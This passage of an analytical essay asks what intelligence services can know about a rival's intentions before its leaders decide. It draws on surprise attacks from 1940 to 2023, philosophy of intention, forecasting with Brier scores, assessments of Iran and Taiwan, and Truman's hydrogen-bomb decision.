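Soviet military intelligence did better, discovering Hitler's intention within two weeks of the directive. Its officers in Berlin reported that he had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March. More warnings followed through the spring, but Stalin thought Hitler would not open a second front while Britain was still fighting, and he suspected that many of the warnings were British attempts to drag him into the war. The Germans attacked on 22 June.

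Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. President Anwar Sadat had told his senior commanders in October 1972 that he meant to go to war with the weapons Egypt already had, and he dismissed his war minister, who disagreed. His aim was limited to crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of the far bank under the protection of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles. In August 1973 Egyptian and Syrian commanders narrowed the choice of dates to a few days in September or October.

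Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief, which Israelis later called "the concept", came partly from an excellent source in Cairo and described fairly accurately what Egypt's leaders had thought until the autumn of 1972. Sadat then changed his mind, but the analysts kept to the concept. On 5 October 1973, with the Egyptian army massed along the canal, the head of military intelligence still considered war unlikely. That night, in London, the same source told the chief of Israel's foreign intelligence service that the attack would come the next day.

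Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. In November, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had had a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack for more than a year. Under the plan, drones would knock out the border's cameras and automatic guns, and gunmen would then pour across. Officials judged such an attack beyond Hamas's ability. They also believed that Hamas wanted quiet so that Gazans could keep their permits to work in Israel. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just rehearsed an assault that closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

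In October 2024 the newspaper described captured minutes of Hamas leadership meetings, which showed that Hamas had first meant to attack in the autumn of 2022 but delayed while it tried to bring in Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The Israeli army's own inquiry concluded that Hamas decided in about May 2023 to attack that October. When Israeli officers first read the plan, they might reasonably have asked whether Hamas had committed itself to it, but Hamas almost certainly had by the time the analyst wrote her warning.

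### Right reports that turned out wrong

In 1941 and 2023, the attackers decided early and then postponed the attack. Such delays are common. Grabo cited a study by the American researcher Barton Whaley of 162 operations for which the attacker had set a date. About 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent early and 51 per cent on schedule. The delays usually had ordinary causes, such as bad weather and unfinished preparations. Bad weather delayed Germany's 1916 attack on Verdun nine times.

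Hitler is said to have postponed his offensive in the west 29 times between November 1939 and May 1940, often at the last minute. The Dutch had an excellent source in Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, who told their military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date and about the postponements. Each of his reports was true when he made it, but after a winter of attacks that never came, the Dutch had stopped believing them. Oster gave them a week's notice of the attack on 10 May, but unlike the Belgians, they did not put their forces on alert. The French seem to have ignored their own intelligence service's warning on 9 May that the Germans would attack the next day.

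A rival's indecision does not easily excuse this kind of failure. Hitler was committed to attacking in the west throughout the winter and changed only the date. The Dutch treated each missed date as evidence against Oster, but it was better evidence that the German army was still waiting for good weather. Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, lost credibility in a similar way over Hitler's attack in 1941, according to the passage of Whaley's study that Grabo quoted.

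Analysts can lose their audience this way even when they name no date. In October 1969 American analysts forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos and repeated the forecast every week for eight weeks. Grabo recalled that they then dropped it because their readers were growing tired of an offensive that did not come, not because the analysts thought it was wrong. They renewed the forecast in January, and the offensive began in mid-February.

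The Soviet Union may still have been undecided about invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 while its army waited. By 1 August, Soviet and allied forces were largely in position to crush the country's reformist government, and American intelligence said so firmly. Moscow then reached a shaky agreement with the Czechoslovak leaders, and American analysts began to put less stress on the danger, although more troops were still arriving. The Politburo made its final decision on 17 August, and the troops went in on the night of the 20th. Nobody could have reported that decision in early August, but Grabo thought the agencies already had excellent evidence of the danger and had put off judging whether Moscow would invade in the hope of getting something more definite.

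### Thirteen surprises

The table below gives the best available dates for thirteen surprise moves, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Where the attacker's commitment was conditional, the table includes the condition.

| Move | First plan | Decision | Execution order | Action | Best warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks in the west | Oct 1939 | autumn 1939 | 9 May 1940, after many false starts | 10 May 1940 | Oster's, a week ahead |
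| Germany attacks the Soviet Union | summer 1940 | between 31 July and late Dec 1940 | 20–21 June 1941 | 22 June 1941 | agents' reports from late Dec 1940 |
| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | Jan 1941 | 5 Nov 1941, if talks failed; final on 1 Dec | 2 Dec 1941 | 7 Dec 1941 | Washington's "war warning" of 27 Nov, which did not mention Hawaii |
| China enters the Korean War | summer 1950 | first half of Oct 1950, disputed | about 18 Oct 1950 | late Oct 1950 | China's own message of 3 Oct |
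| Soviet missiles go to Cuba | May 1962 | 24 May 1962, if Castro agreed; he had by 10 June | by July 1962 | early to mid-Sept 1962 | McCone's, from 10 Aug |
| Soviet bloc invades Czechoslovakia | spring 1968 | 17 Aug 1968 | by 20 Aug 1968 | 20–21 Aug 1968 | US reports by early Aug that the troops were ready |
| Egypt and Syria attack Israel | by 1972 | Oct 1972 (Egypt) | early Oct 1973 | 6 Oct 1973 | the source in Cairo, the night before |
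| Soviet Union invades Afghanistan | March 1979 | 8 Dec 1979, or 12 Dec | 24 Dec 1979 | 25–27 Dec 1979 | US alerts of 19 and 22 Dec |
| Argentina seizes the Falklands | Dec 1981–Jan 1982 | 26 March 1982 | 31 March–1 April 1982 | 2 April 1982 | of the danger, July 1981; of the date, 31 March |
| Iraq invades Kuwait | by July 1990 | late July 1990, if talks failed; confirmed 1 Aug | about 1 Aug 1990 | 2 Aug 1990 | a Pentagon analyst's, from 19 July |
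| Russia seizes Crimea | unknown | 23 Feb 2014, by Putin's account | by 27 Feb 2014 | 27 Feb 2014 | none on the public record |
| Russia invades Ukraine | by autumn 2021 | by mid-Feb 2022, perhaps much earlier | unknown | 24 Feb 2022 | US disclosures from late 2021 |
| Hamas attacks Israel | by 2022 | about May 2023 | 6–7 Oct 2023 | 7 Oct 2023 | a copy of the plan, over a year ahead |

In six of the thirteen cases, the attacker had committed itself at least a month before it acted. These are the two German offensives, Pearl Harbor, Cuba, and the attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023. A well-placed spy could have reported the commitment in time for the victim to respond, and in several cases one did. The claim that there was nothing to find is therefore false for the weeks or months between the commitment and the act in these cases.

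In another six cases, China, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan, the Falklands, Kuwait and Crimea, leaders made the final decision roughly three weeks or less before the first action. These cases support the premise that attackers often decide late. The date of Putin's decision to invade Ukraine is too uncertain to place that case in either group.

Late decisions explain much less of the surprise than this near tie suggests. In every case but Crimea, the victims or their allies already had good reason to expect trouble, usually because they had seen the attacker's forces preparing or heard its threats. The late decision explains only why nobody could give firm warning much earlier. In Crimea it might account for most of the surprise, but the date of that decision rests on Putin's word.

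The count depends on whether a conditional commitment qualifies as a decision. If it doesn't, Japan decided on 1 December 1941, six days before Pearl Harbor, and there are seven late decisions instead of six. Cuba stays in the early group either way, because Castro removed the condition in June.

These figures do not give a general rate. All thirteen cases are on the list because a government acted and somebody was surprised. Governments must often consider an attack, prepare for it and then abandon it. An analyst who reports in such a case that the rival has not decided is right, but there is no parliamentary inquiry to record it. Whaley's figures also omit operations that the attacker called off, since those that started late, early and on time add up to 100 per cent.

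An attack that leaders consider and then abandon may leave no evidence for historians to find, as when a president drops the idea after a private talk with his defence minister. Hitler's planned invasion of Britain is an exception. He postponed it indefinitely in September 1940, but historians know a great deal about it because Germany had assembled barges along the Channel coast and later lost control of its archives when it lost the war. If the Soviet leaders had stayed out of Afghanistan after their debate in March 1979, few people would now be discussing the transcript. Among all the attacks that governments have seriously considered, the share with no settled intention behind them is therefore probably much higher than these thirteen cases suggest.

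The dates may be biased in the opposite direction. A government that plans for a year leaves many documents, while the evidence for a sudden decision is often just the leader's own account. When better records have appeared, as they have for the Falklands and Kuwait, historians have tended to date the decisions earlier. They have no comparable records for Crimea or the invasion of Ukraine, so those dates may move as well.

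## What can be known before anyone has decided?

Some governments that consider an attack are undecided, and an intelligence service that reports this is right. But the lack of a decision excuses the analysts only if it also means there is nothing to know. A leader who hasn't decided can reasonably believe that about his own choice, but the people watching him cannot.

### Why a leader can't look up his own decision

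The Oxford philosophers Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) that nobody can be certain what he will do while he is still deciding whether to do it. Their argument applies to a leader who has not yet decided.

A minister deciding whether to resign can't settle the question by studying his own habits, as he might to predict whether he will be seasick on a ferry. He has to weigh the reasons and decide. Once he has decided, he is certain what he will do, and his certainty doesn't rest on evidence about his past behaviour. If he claims to know that he will resign but says he hasn't decided yet, either he has already decided, or he is treating his resignation as something that will happen to him, like seasickness, rather than something he will choose.

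The argument applies only to the minister. His wife isn't deciding whether he will resign, so she can treat the question as one of evidence. She may remember that he has threatened to resign four times and stayed each time. If she predicts that he will stay, he is still free to do either, and she may well be right. Even for the minister, the argument rules out only certainty. He can think he will probably stay while he is still making up his mind.

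The minister's choice is a mystery by Nye's test, because a spy who asked him would get an honest "I don't know". But an analyst can still judge what he is likely to do, even though he has not decided. British analysts did this in July 1981, when they described what Argentina would probably do if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer of the Falklands.

An outside prediction can fail because the person concerned hears of it. A minister who reads in the newspaper that he never resigns may resign to prove the newspaper wrong. A published forecast about a foreign leader can affect his choice in the same way, so analysts who publish one have to allow for that effect.

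### What a decision adds

If analysts can predict a choice before anyone makes it, what difference does the decision make? In *Two Faces of Intention*, the American philosopher Michael Bratman disagreed with philosophers who held that an intention is only a combination of desires and beliefs. "We are planning creatures", he wrote, and we often settle in advance what we will do later.

The Karsian president shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose he longs to take the valley back and, knowing his own temper, believes he will probably order an attack one day. But he hasn't decided to, and he may be hoping that a good colleague will talk him out of it. On Bratman's view, he does not yet intend to attack.

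Bratman thought intending differs from desiring in three ways. A person who intends to do something starts working out how to do it, stops considering options that would get in the way, and tends not to reopen the question unless something important changes. All three affect what people do, so outsiders have some chance of noticing them. The first is weak evidence of intention, since a staff officer writing a contingency plan also works out how to do something. The other two are stronger evidence. For example, Gromyko stopped discussing with his deputy whether to send troops to Afghanistan, which was a better sign of commitment than any plan in the defence ministry.

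Plans in Bratman's sense are usually partial, and people fill in the details later. So in December 1940 Hitler could intend to attack the Soviet Union without having chosen a date. A conditional intention is also a partial plan, and it exists from the day someone adopts it, even if the condition is never met.

A leader can have a disposition without having a plan, so analysts can look for evidence of his disposition years before he decides anything. They can examine his conduct in earlier crises, whom he promotes, and which advisers he has stopped seeing.

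Intention also takes other forms, which are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a puzzle how intending to do something in the future relates to acting intentionally now and to the further intention, or purpose, with which someone acts. American analysts correctly identified the further intention behind the Soviet battalion at Bagram, but they could infer little from it about whether Soviet leaders would later form an intention to invade.

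### A forecast of 0.31

A numerical example shows how much an analyst can know about an undecided leader. In a variation on the Karsia and Velland case, the Karsian cabinet has passed no resolution about what to do if the talks fail, and the president hasn't thought that far ahead. Velland's analysts put the chance that the talks will fail at 0.4. From what they know of the president, they put the chance that he would attack at 0.7 if the talks failed and 0.05 if the talks succeeded.

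The chance of an attack is then 0.4 × 0.7 for the path through failure, plus 0.6 × 0.05 for the path through success. That is 0.28 + 0.03, or 0.31. No source in Karsia can honestly give a yes or no answer about whether it will attack, but the analysts can still give a useful estimate of about three in ten.

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good such forecasts are. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, so a lower score is better. If the true chance is p and the analyst states q, the expected score is:

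p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The analyst can bring the second part down to zero by stating the true chance, but she can't change the first. With p at 0.31, her best expected score is 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21. A colleague who says an attack is certain not to happen can expect 0.31, one who says it is certain to happen can expect 0.69, and one who says fifty-fifty can expect 0.25.

Once the talks end, the best expected score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, if they failed, and 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 0.05, if they succeeded. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 0.11. Learning how the talks ended therefore removes nearly half of the expected error, even though the president still hasn't decided.

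| Stage | Chance of attack | Best expected Brier score | What a perfect spy hears in the palace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks under way | 0.31 | 0.21 | he has not decided |
| Talks have succeeded | 0.05 | 0.05 | he has not decided |
| Talks have failed | 0.70 | 0.21 | he has not decided |
| President has chosen | close to 0 or 1 | close to 0 | his choice |

The spy sends the same true report at the first three stages, even though the danger ranges from one in twenty to seven in ten. When the talks fail, the analysts become much more worried but no surer of the outcome, because their expected error is still 0.21.

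Suppose instead that the cabinet has resolved to attack only if the talks fail, and will reliably keep to this. Until the talks end, the best forecast is a 0.4 chance of attack, with an expected score of 0.24, slightly worse than before. A spy who steals the resolution doesn't make that forecast any more certain, but she does tell Velland that the attack depends on the talks. Once their outcome is known, the expected score improves to zero.

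Real analysts can't measure a figure like 0.7 for one man in one crisis. They have to estimate it from a few earlier crises, which were all different. It also takes a long run of forecasts to tell whether they estimated well, because a single result can't distinguish skill from luck. If Karsia attacks, the analyst who said 0.31 scores a poor 0.48, and a colleague who guessed "yes" on a hunch scores a perfect zero.

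It is also unclear how much of the remaining error of 0.11 is impossible to remove. Someone who knew the president better could beat that score if his character already settles what he would do, but not if nothing about him settles it yet.

### Can a government ever be confident about a rival?

Scholars of international relations have long argued about a broader version of this problem. One of the basic assumptions of American political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of great powers is that no state can be certain of another's intentions. He argues that intentions exist in leaders' minds, where nobody else can see them, and can change quickly, so a government that is friendly today may be hostile in ten years.

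Sebastian Rosato argued in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that great powers can rarely be confident that their rivals' intentions are peaceful, either now or later. He argued that the two sides still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage even in the periods that look like the best evidence against him, including the warming between Britain and the United States around 1900 and the end of the Cold War. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a summary of the argument for policymakers, concludes that great powers that cannot be confident of each other's intentions build up their forces and alliances, which can set off arms races and crises.

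Charles Glaser and three other scholars disputed an earlier version of Rosato's case in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015). One reply is that a state's motives matter more than its intentions of the moment and last longer. A government that wants only to be safe will intend different things in different circumstances, but it will still want to be safe. Another reply is that some actions are informative because a hostile state would lose too much by faking them.

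Suppose Velland thinks Karsia is equally likely to want only security or to want the valley so much that it would accept almost any loss to get it. Karsia then pulls its tanks back from the border. If six in ten security-minded governments would do that, but only one in ten greedy ones would, Velland should raise its estimate of the chance that Karsia is security-minded from 0.5 to about 0.86. Mikhail Gorbachev sent a signal of this kind in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million men.

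Much of this dispute is about how much confidence is enough. Rosato is right that 0.86 falls short of confidence when being wrong means losing a war, and that the tanks can come back under the next president. Glaser and his colleagues are right that a government at 0.86 should behave differently from one at 0.5. The time span also matters a great deal. A 2 per cent chance of attack each year adds up to about one in three over twenty years. For decisions that last for decades, such as whether to let an alliance lapse, the pessimists have the stronger case. Strategic warning covers weeks or months, during which the rival's leaders and army mostly stay the same, so evidence about them is much more useful.

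The pessimists' view also doesn't help defend analysts who were surprised. If nobody can be confident that a rival is peaceful, the sensible response is to prepare for the worst, so "we couldn't have known" is an argument for having prepared.

Governments do not always use the evidence they have. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), examined some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting a rival leader in person, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services mostly counted weapons and inferred intentions from the count, because they knew most about weapons.

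The split between President Bush's advisers and the warning analysts before the invasion of Kuwait fits her account well. A leader can be charmed by a rival who is leaning towards war, and an analyst who counts tanks has little to go on before the tanks move. Neither gives much weight to what would make an undecided rival choose war, which is the most important thing to know about it.

### Iran and the bomb

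The American government regularly publishes statements about what its rivals have not decided. The best known concerns Iran. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies completed a national estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, and the government released its main conclusions on 3 December. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a later CIA study, reprints them. The first is a high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

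In a footnote, the agencies limited "nuclear weapons program" to designing and building weapons and to secret uranium work. This left out the enrichment that Iran was doing openly, although enriching uranium is the hardest part of making a bomb. They also wrote that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open, and that they did not know whether it currently intended to develop one. Two years earlier, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out, they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

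Few readers took it that way. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”*, thought the finding removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Phillips (2008), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that it had set back American efforts to contain Iran. They disagreed about whether to welcome the estimate, but both saw that it had reassured people. Readers understood its opening sentence, which was about work that had stopped four years earlier, as a statement about what Iran would do.

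The agencies had said something useful about what Iran would do. In a passage printed in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, they inferred from the halt that Iran weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb rather than rushing to build one regardless of the consequences. They thought the right mixture of pressure and opportunity might therefore persuade Iran's leaders to extend the halt, though they found it hard to say what that mixture would be. This judgement about Iran's disposition would have made a better opening sentence than the one they chose.

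In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was larger than ever and unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. President Trump dismissed her statement in June, saying he thought Iran was very close to having a bomb. Both could have been right, because a country can be able to build a weapon quickly even though nobody has given the order.

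Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States then bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Just before the American strikes, officials told The New York Times that Iran still hadn't decided to build a bomb, but that it would probably move towards one if the United States attacked the enrichment plant at Fordo or if Israel killed Khamenei. This was much more useful to a president than "Iran has not decided", because the officials had named events that were likely to change Iran's mind and that the United States and Israel controlled.

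The Americans bombed Fordo within days, and Khamenei died in a joint US-Israeli strike on 28 February 2026, at the start of another war. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. In March the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its annual threat assessment, which contains no judgement on whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. By July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, the agencies believed that the new leader wanted a bomb more than his father had, and that Khamenei's killing had intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. They had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons work. The June 2025 forecast therefore looks right about what Iran's leaders would want, but it is too early to say whether it correctly predicted their actions.

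Some newspapers reported the July assessment as though Mojtaba Khamenei had already decided to build a nuclear weapon, as in Ynet's headline *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). But Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* explains that the agencies based the assessment on material collected before the war, including intercepted conversations, and not on new intelligence from his time in power. He had been in hiding since the strike that killed his father and had little contact with other officials. The agencies had fairly good evidence of what he wanted before he took power, but very little about what he had ordered since.

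Officials can also make an undecided government sound dangerous by choosing different words. In September 2026 reporters learned of a classified American assessment of Saudi Arabia, which Gulf News summarised in the title *Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. "Has not ruled out" and "has not decided to build" can describe exactly the same position. The Saudi wording worried members of Congress, who were considering a civilian nuclear agreement with the kingdom, while the Iranian wording of 2007 had reassured people, though neither wording indicated how likely a bomb was.

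### China and 2027

The Taiwan statements have been read in even more ways. China claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. Then-CIA director William Burns later said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026).

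All of this was about being ready, but many people took Burns's remark to mean that 2027 was the date of the war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agencies' latest view contradicted that reading. In their March 2026 assessment, the agencies wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027", and that they had no fixed timeline for unification and would prefer to achieve it without force.

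The sentence covers only an invasion in 2027 and rests on the evidence available that March. On the same page, the agencies wrote that the Chinese armed forces were still developing plans to take Taiwan by force if ordered to. The two statements are consistent because "plan" can mean a contingency plan or an intention to act. In the agencies' account, China has a contingency plan to invade, but its leaders do not intend to use it in 2027.

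Headline writers made the sentence broader. The Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) turned a lack of current plans into a low probability of invasion. The next day, the EurAsian Times' *China Will Not Invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) ruled an invasion out. But leaders who have no plan to invade next year can make one, as Sadat and Khrushchev both showed. The Washington Times (2026) complained that the agencies had minimised the threat. Many people did read the text that way, but it says that Beijing might use force and lists what it would consider first.

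A much better statement came in the autumn from officials who spoke anonymously to Reuters. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), they thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely for two reasons. Xi's campaign against corruption had disrupted the armed forces so badly that only two active members, including Xi, remained on the seven-seat commission that runs them. Beijing also wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. China might look increasingly to force if the governing Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth term, and above all if President Lai Ching-te won re-election, and one official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty".

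This has the same form as the Karsian example, with an election in place of the talks. The officials gave no numbers, but they named the event to watch and said which result would raise the danger. They could do this without knowing what Xi had decided, and he may not have made a decision. The Examiner's "unlikely" fairly described the officials' view. They based that view on the state of the Chinese army and the date of the election, and the lack of a current plan would not have been enough to support it.

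People have also misread the date as an alarm. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that talk of 2027 distorts priorities and spreads needless panic. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, still prepares his forces for that year. He treats it as a deadline for readiness, not a forecast, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). His position is consistent with the agencies' sentence, because an army that takes years to prepare can't wait until a rival has decided.

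### What "has not decided" leaves out

An official who says that a rival has not decided may have good evidence that its leaders are putting off the choice, or may only have seen no sign of a decision, like the British analysts of 1 April 1982. Readers usually can't tell which is true. Even analysts who correctly report indecision can forecast badly, as did those MacEachin describes, who were more certain of what the Politburo would choose than its own members were.

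To be useful, the report needs at least a probability, the events that would change it, and an estimate of how quickly the rival could act once it decided. In the original Karsian story, the army crossed the border three weeks after the president's decision. If Velland needs four weeks to call up its reserves, it has to start before there is any intention to find, because even a spy's report on the day of the decision would come too late. Before the 2026 war, Iran had more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The absence of an order to finish the work matters less when little of it remains.

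Velland can also act on a probability. If calling up the reserves costs a fifth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth doing whenever the chance of attack is above 0.2, so 0.31 is enough. The call-up might frighten Karsia into attacking, as Pym feared a submarine might provoke Argentina, and the analysts would have to include that risk in their estimate.

### The use of the time before a decision

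An undecided rival is more dangerous than a peaceful one, but its leaders are easier to influence than leaders who have decided, because they are still weighing reasons. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argued that people with limited time are right not to keep reopening questions they have settled. The same habit makes a leader hard to move once he has decided. When Reagan telephoned Galtieri on 1 April 1982, the junta had decided six days earlier and its fleet was at sea. An offer or a threat in early March would have reached leaders who, as far as anyone can tell, were still undecided.

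Velland has two obvious ways to reduce the 0.31 chance of attack. It can make a better offer at the talks, and if that halves the chance of failure to 0.2, the chance of attack falls to 0.18. Or it can deter Karsia by showing that an attack would bring heavy losses. If that cuts the chance of attack after failed talks from 0.7 to 0.4, the overall chance falls to 0.19, about the same as with the better offer. But Karsia's president cannot bear public humiliation, so a public threat might instead raise the 0.7 to 0.9 and the overall chance to 0.39. Velland's analysts can't tell their government what he has decided, but because they know his disposition, they can advise it to make the offer, or at least to make the threat in private.

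If the Karsian cabinet had already decided to attack if the talks failed, a better offer would still work, because it would keep the talks from failing. A threat would have to persuade the cabinet to reverse its decision, which is harder. So it matters a good deal whether the rival is undecided or has a conditional intention, even when the chance of attack is about the same.

Some governments use the time to strike first. Israel and the United States did so in June 2025, when American agencies believed that Iran was undecided. Bombing can destroy equipment and delay a weapons program, and the July 2026 reports of no renewed enrichment are some evidence that it did. But bombing can also lead the rival government to decide in favor of a bomb. American officials told The New York Times that Iranians who had always called a bomb the only real deterrent may now have more influence. Asharq Al-Awsat's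 *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that analysts had concluded that same month that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position in negotiations.

A warning that works tends to look wrong afterwards. If Velland hears that the probability of an attack is 0.31, improves its offer and gets a deal, there is no attack, and some member of parliament will ask why the analysts were so worried. An analyst can protect herself a little by stating what the forecast assumes, such as that Velland's offer stays the same.

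With Taiwan, that assumption is the hardest part. The American agencies believe that when Beijing decides whether to use force, it will consider whether the United States would fight. That depends on an American president, possibly one not yet elected. As of October 2026, Trump had held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and was calling it a "negotiating chip". To forecast Xi's choice, American analysts would first have to forecast their own government's, and even complete access to the White House might not make that possible.

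## Have states begun great weapons programmes by decision or by drift?

An army can start a war overnight, but even a rich country has needed about three years to build its first nuclear weapon. Much of that time goes into laboratories, reactors and budgets, and this work can look the same whether or not anyone has decided to make a bomb. Drift, in which a commitment grows through many small steps that nobody regarded as the decision, is therefore more likely in weapons programmes than in wars. Soviet leaders drifted part of the way into invading Afghanistan in 1979, but Brezhnev still had to agree to the invasion. Nuclear programmes are also the closest precedent for a state trying to build AGI before its rivals.

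### How a government can commit itself without choosing

People usually explain a state's actions as if the state were a person who wanted something, compared the options and chose one. The American political scientist Graham Allison called this the Rational Actor model in *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, and offered two alternatives. In his Organizational Process model, a government is a collection of large organisations that mostly follow their own routines. Leaders can choose among these organisations' existing plans but can rarely get a new one at short notice. In his Bureaucratic Politics model, policy results from bargaining between officials who want different things, and it may be something none of them wanted.

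Allison used routine to explain a puzzle about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to keep them secret, yet his soldiers left the launch sites without camouflage and laid out the anti-aircraft sites in a pattern American analysts already knew from photographs of the Soviet Union. This combination is hard to explain as one person's plan, but much easier to explain if the crews had always built sites that way and nobody told them to change.

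Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objected that the models leave out accidents, such as the American spy plane that strayed over the Soviet Union at the height of the crisis. But a government can still end up doing something that no official chose, even if Allison's account of how this happens needs revision.

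The American sociologist Carol Weiss described a more gradual way for this to happen. In the 1970s she interviewed more than 150 senior officials in mental health agencies about how they used research when making decisions. Many found the question difficult because they didn't think they made decisions. They drafted memos, approved budgets and answered letters. In a 1980 article Weiss called the result "decision accretion". Each small step rules out a few options until only one course is left, without anyone remembering having chosen it.

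The officials Weiss studied were not building reactors, and a bomb costs so much that somebody eventually has to approve the spending. A weapons programme can probably grow by accretion in its early years, when it is cheap and its staff can describe it as research, but it is less likely to get money for factories that way.

### What it would take for a state to intend a bomb

If a programme can grow without anyone choosing it, it is unclear whose intention an intelligence service should look for. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have its own beliefs and aims, which may differ from those of its members.

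Suppose three ministers in Karsia must decide whether to build a nuclear weapon. They agree that Karsia should build one if Velland is building one and Karsia can afford it, but not otherwise.

| Minister | Is Velland building one? | Can Karsia afford it? | Should Karsia build one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | yes | yes | yes |
| Foreign affairs | yes | no | no |
| Finance | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

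Karsia does not build a bomb if the ministers vote on the final question, but it does if they vote on the two reasons and then apply their rule, even though two of the three think it shouldn't. A spy who got an honest answer from each minister in private would still have to find out which procedure the committee used.

List and Pettit require little of an agent. One of their examples is a small robot on a table that finds toppled cylinders and sets them upright. It has something like a belief about where the cylinders are and something like a goal, and it acts on them. On a view like this, a state would count as intending to build a bomb if its offices worked together towards one and found another way when something blocked them. It would not be enough for one office to make plutonium for power stations and another to study explosives, each for its own purposes, even if together they amounted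 to most of a bomb programme.

The members of a state can have an intention that the state itself lacks. A department head may have resolved to give the country a bomb and be arranging his budget accordingly. An analyst who discovers this plan has discovered only what the department head wants to do, unless the department head can commit the government.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and its power has no known upper limit. *Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling 2020) recounts that McGeorge Bundy, who became President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought there was "no turning back" from President Truman's announcement that the United States would seek to develop one. Warner Schilling subtitled his 1961 article on the same event "How to Decide Without Actually Choosing". He thought Truman had made the smallest decision he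 could, settling the immediate quarrel and leaving the larger questions for later.

Before 1945, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had recognised that a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, might be possible. Two years later they still thought it was a long way off without a major investment. In late 1949, according to Young and Schilling, it was still only a hypothetical possibility. Defence money was so tight that work could not go further without the president's authority, so small steps alone could not have been enough to develop the bomb.

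Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On 5 October Lewis Strauss urged his four colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, to make an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. At his request they referred the question to their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which Robert Oppenheimer chaired. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and said unanimously that it hoped the weapon could be avoided. Most of its members wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons, and pointed out that instruments could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

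The Atomic Energy commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. In November their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Ten days later Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson put off another and went back and forth between Lilienthal and Johnson.

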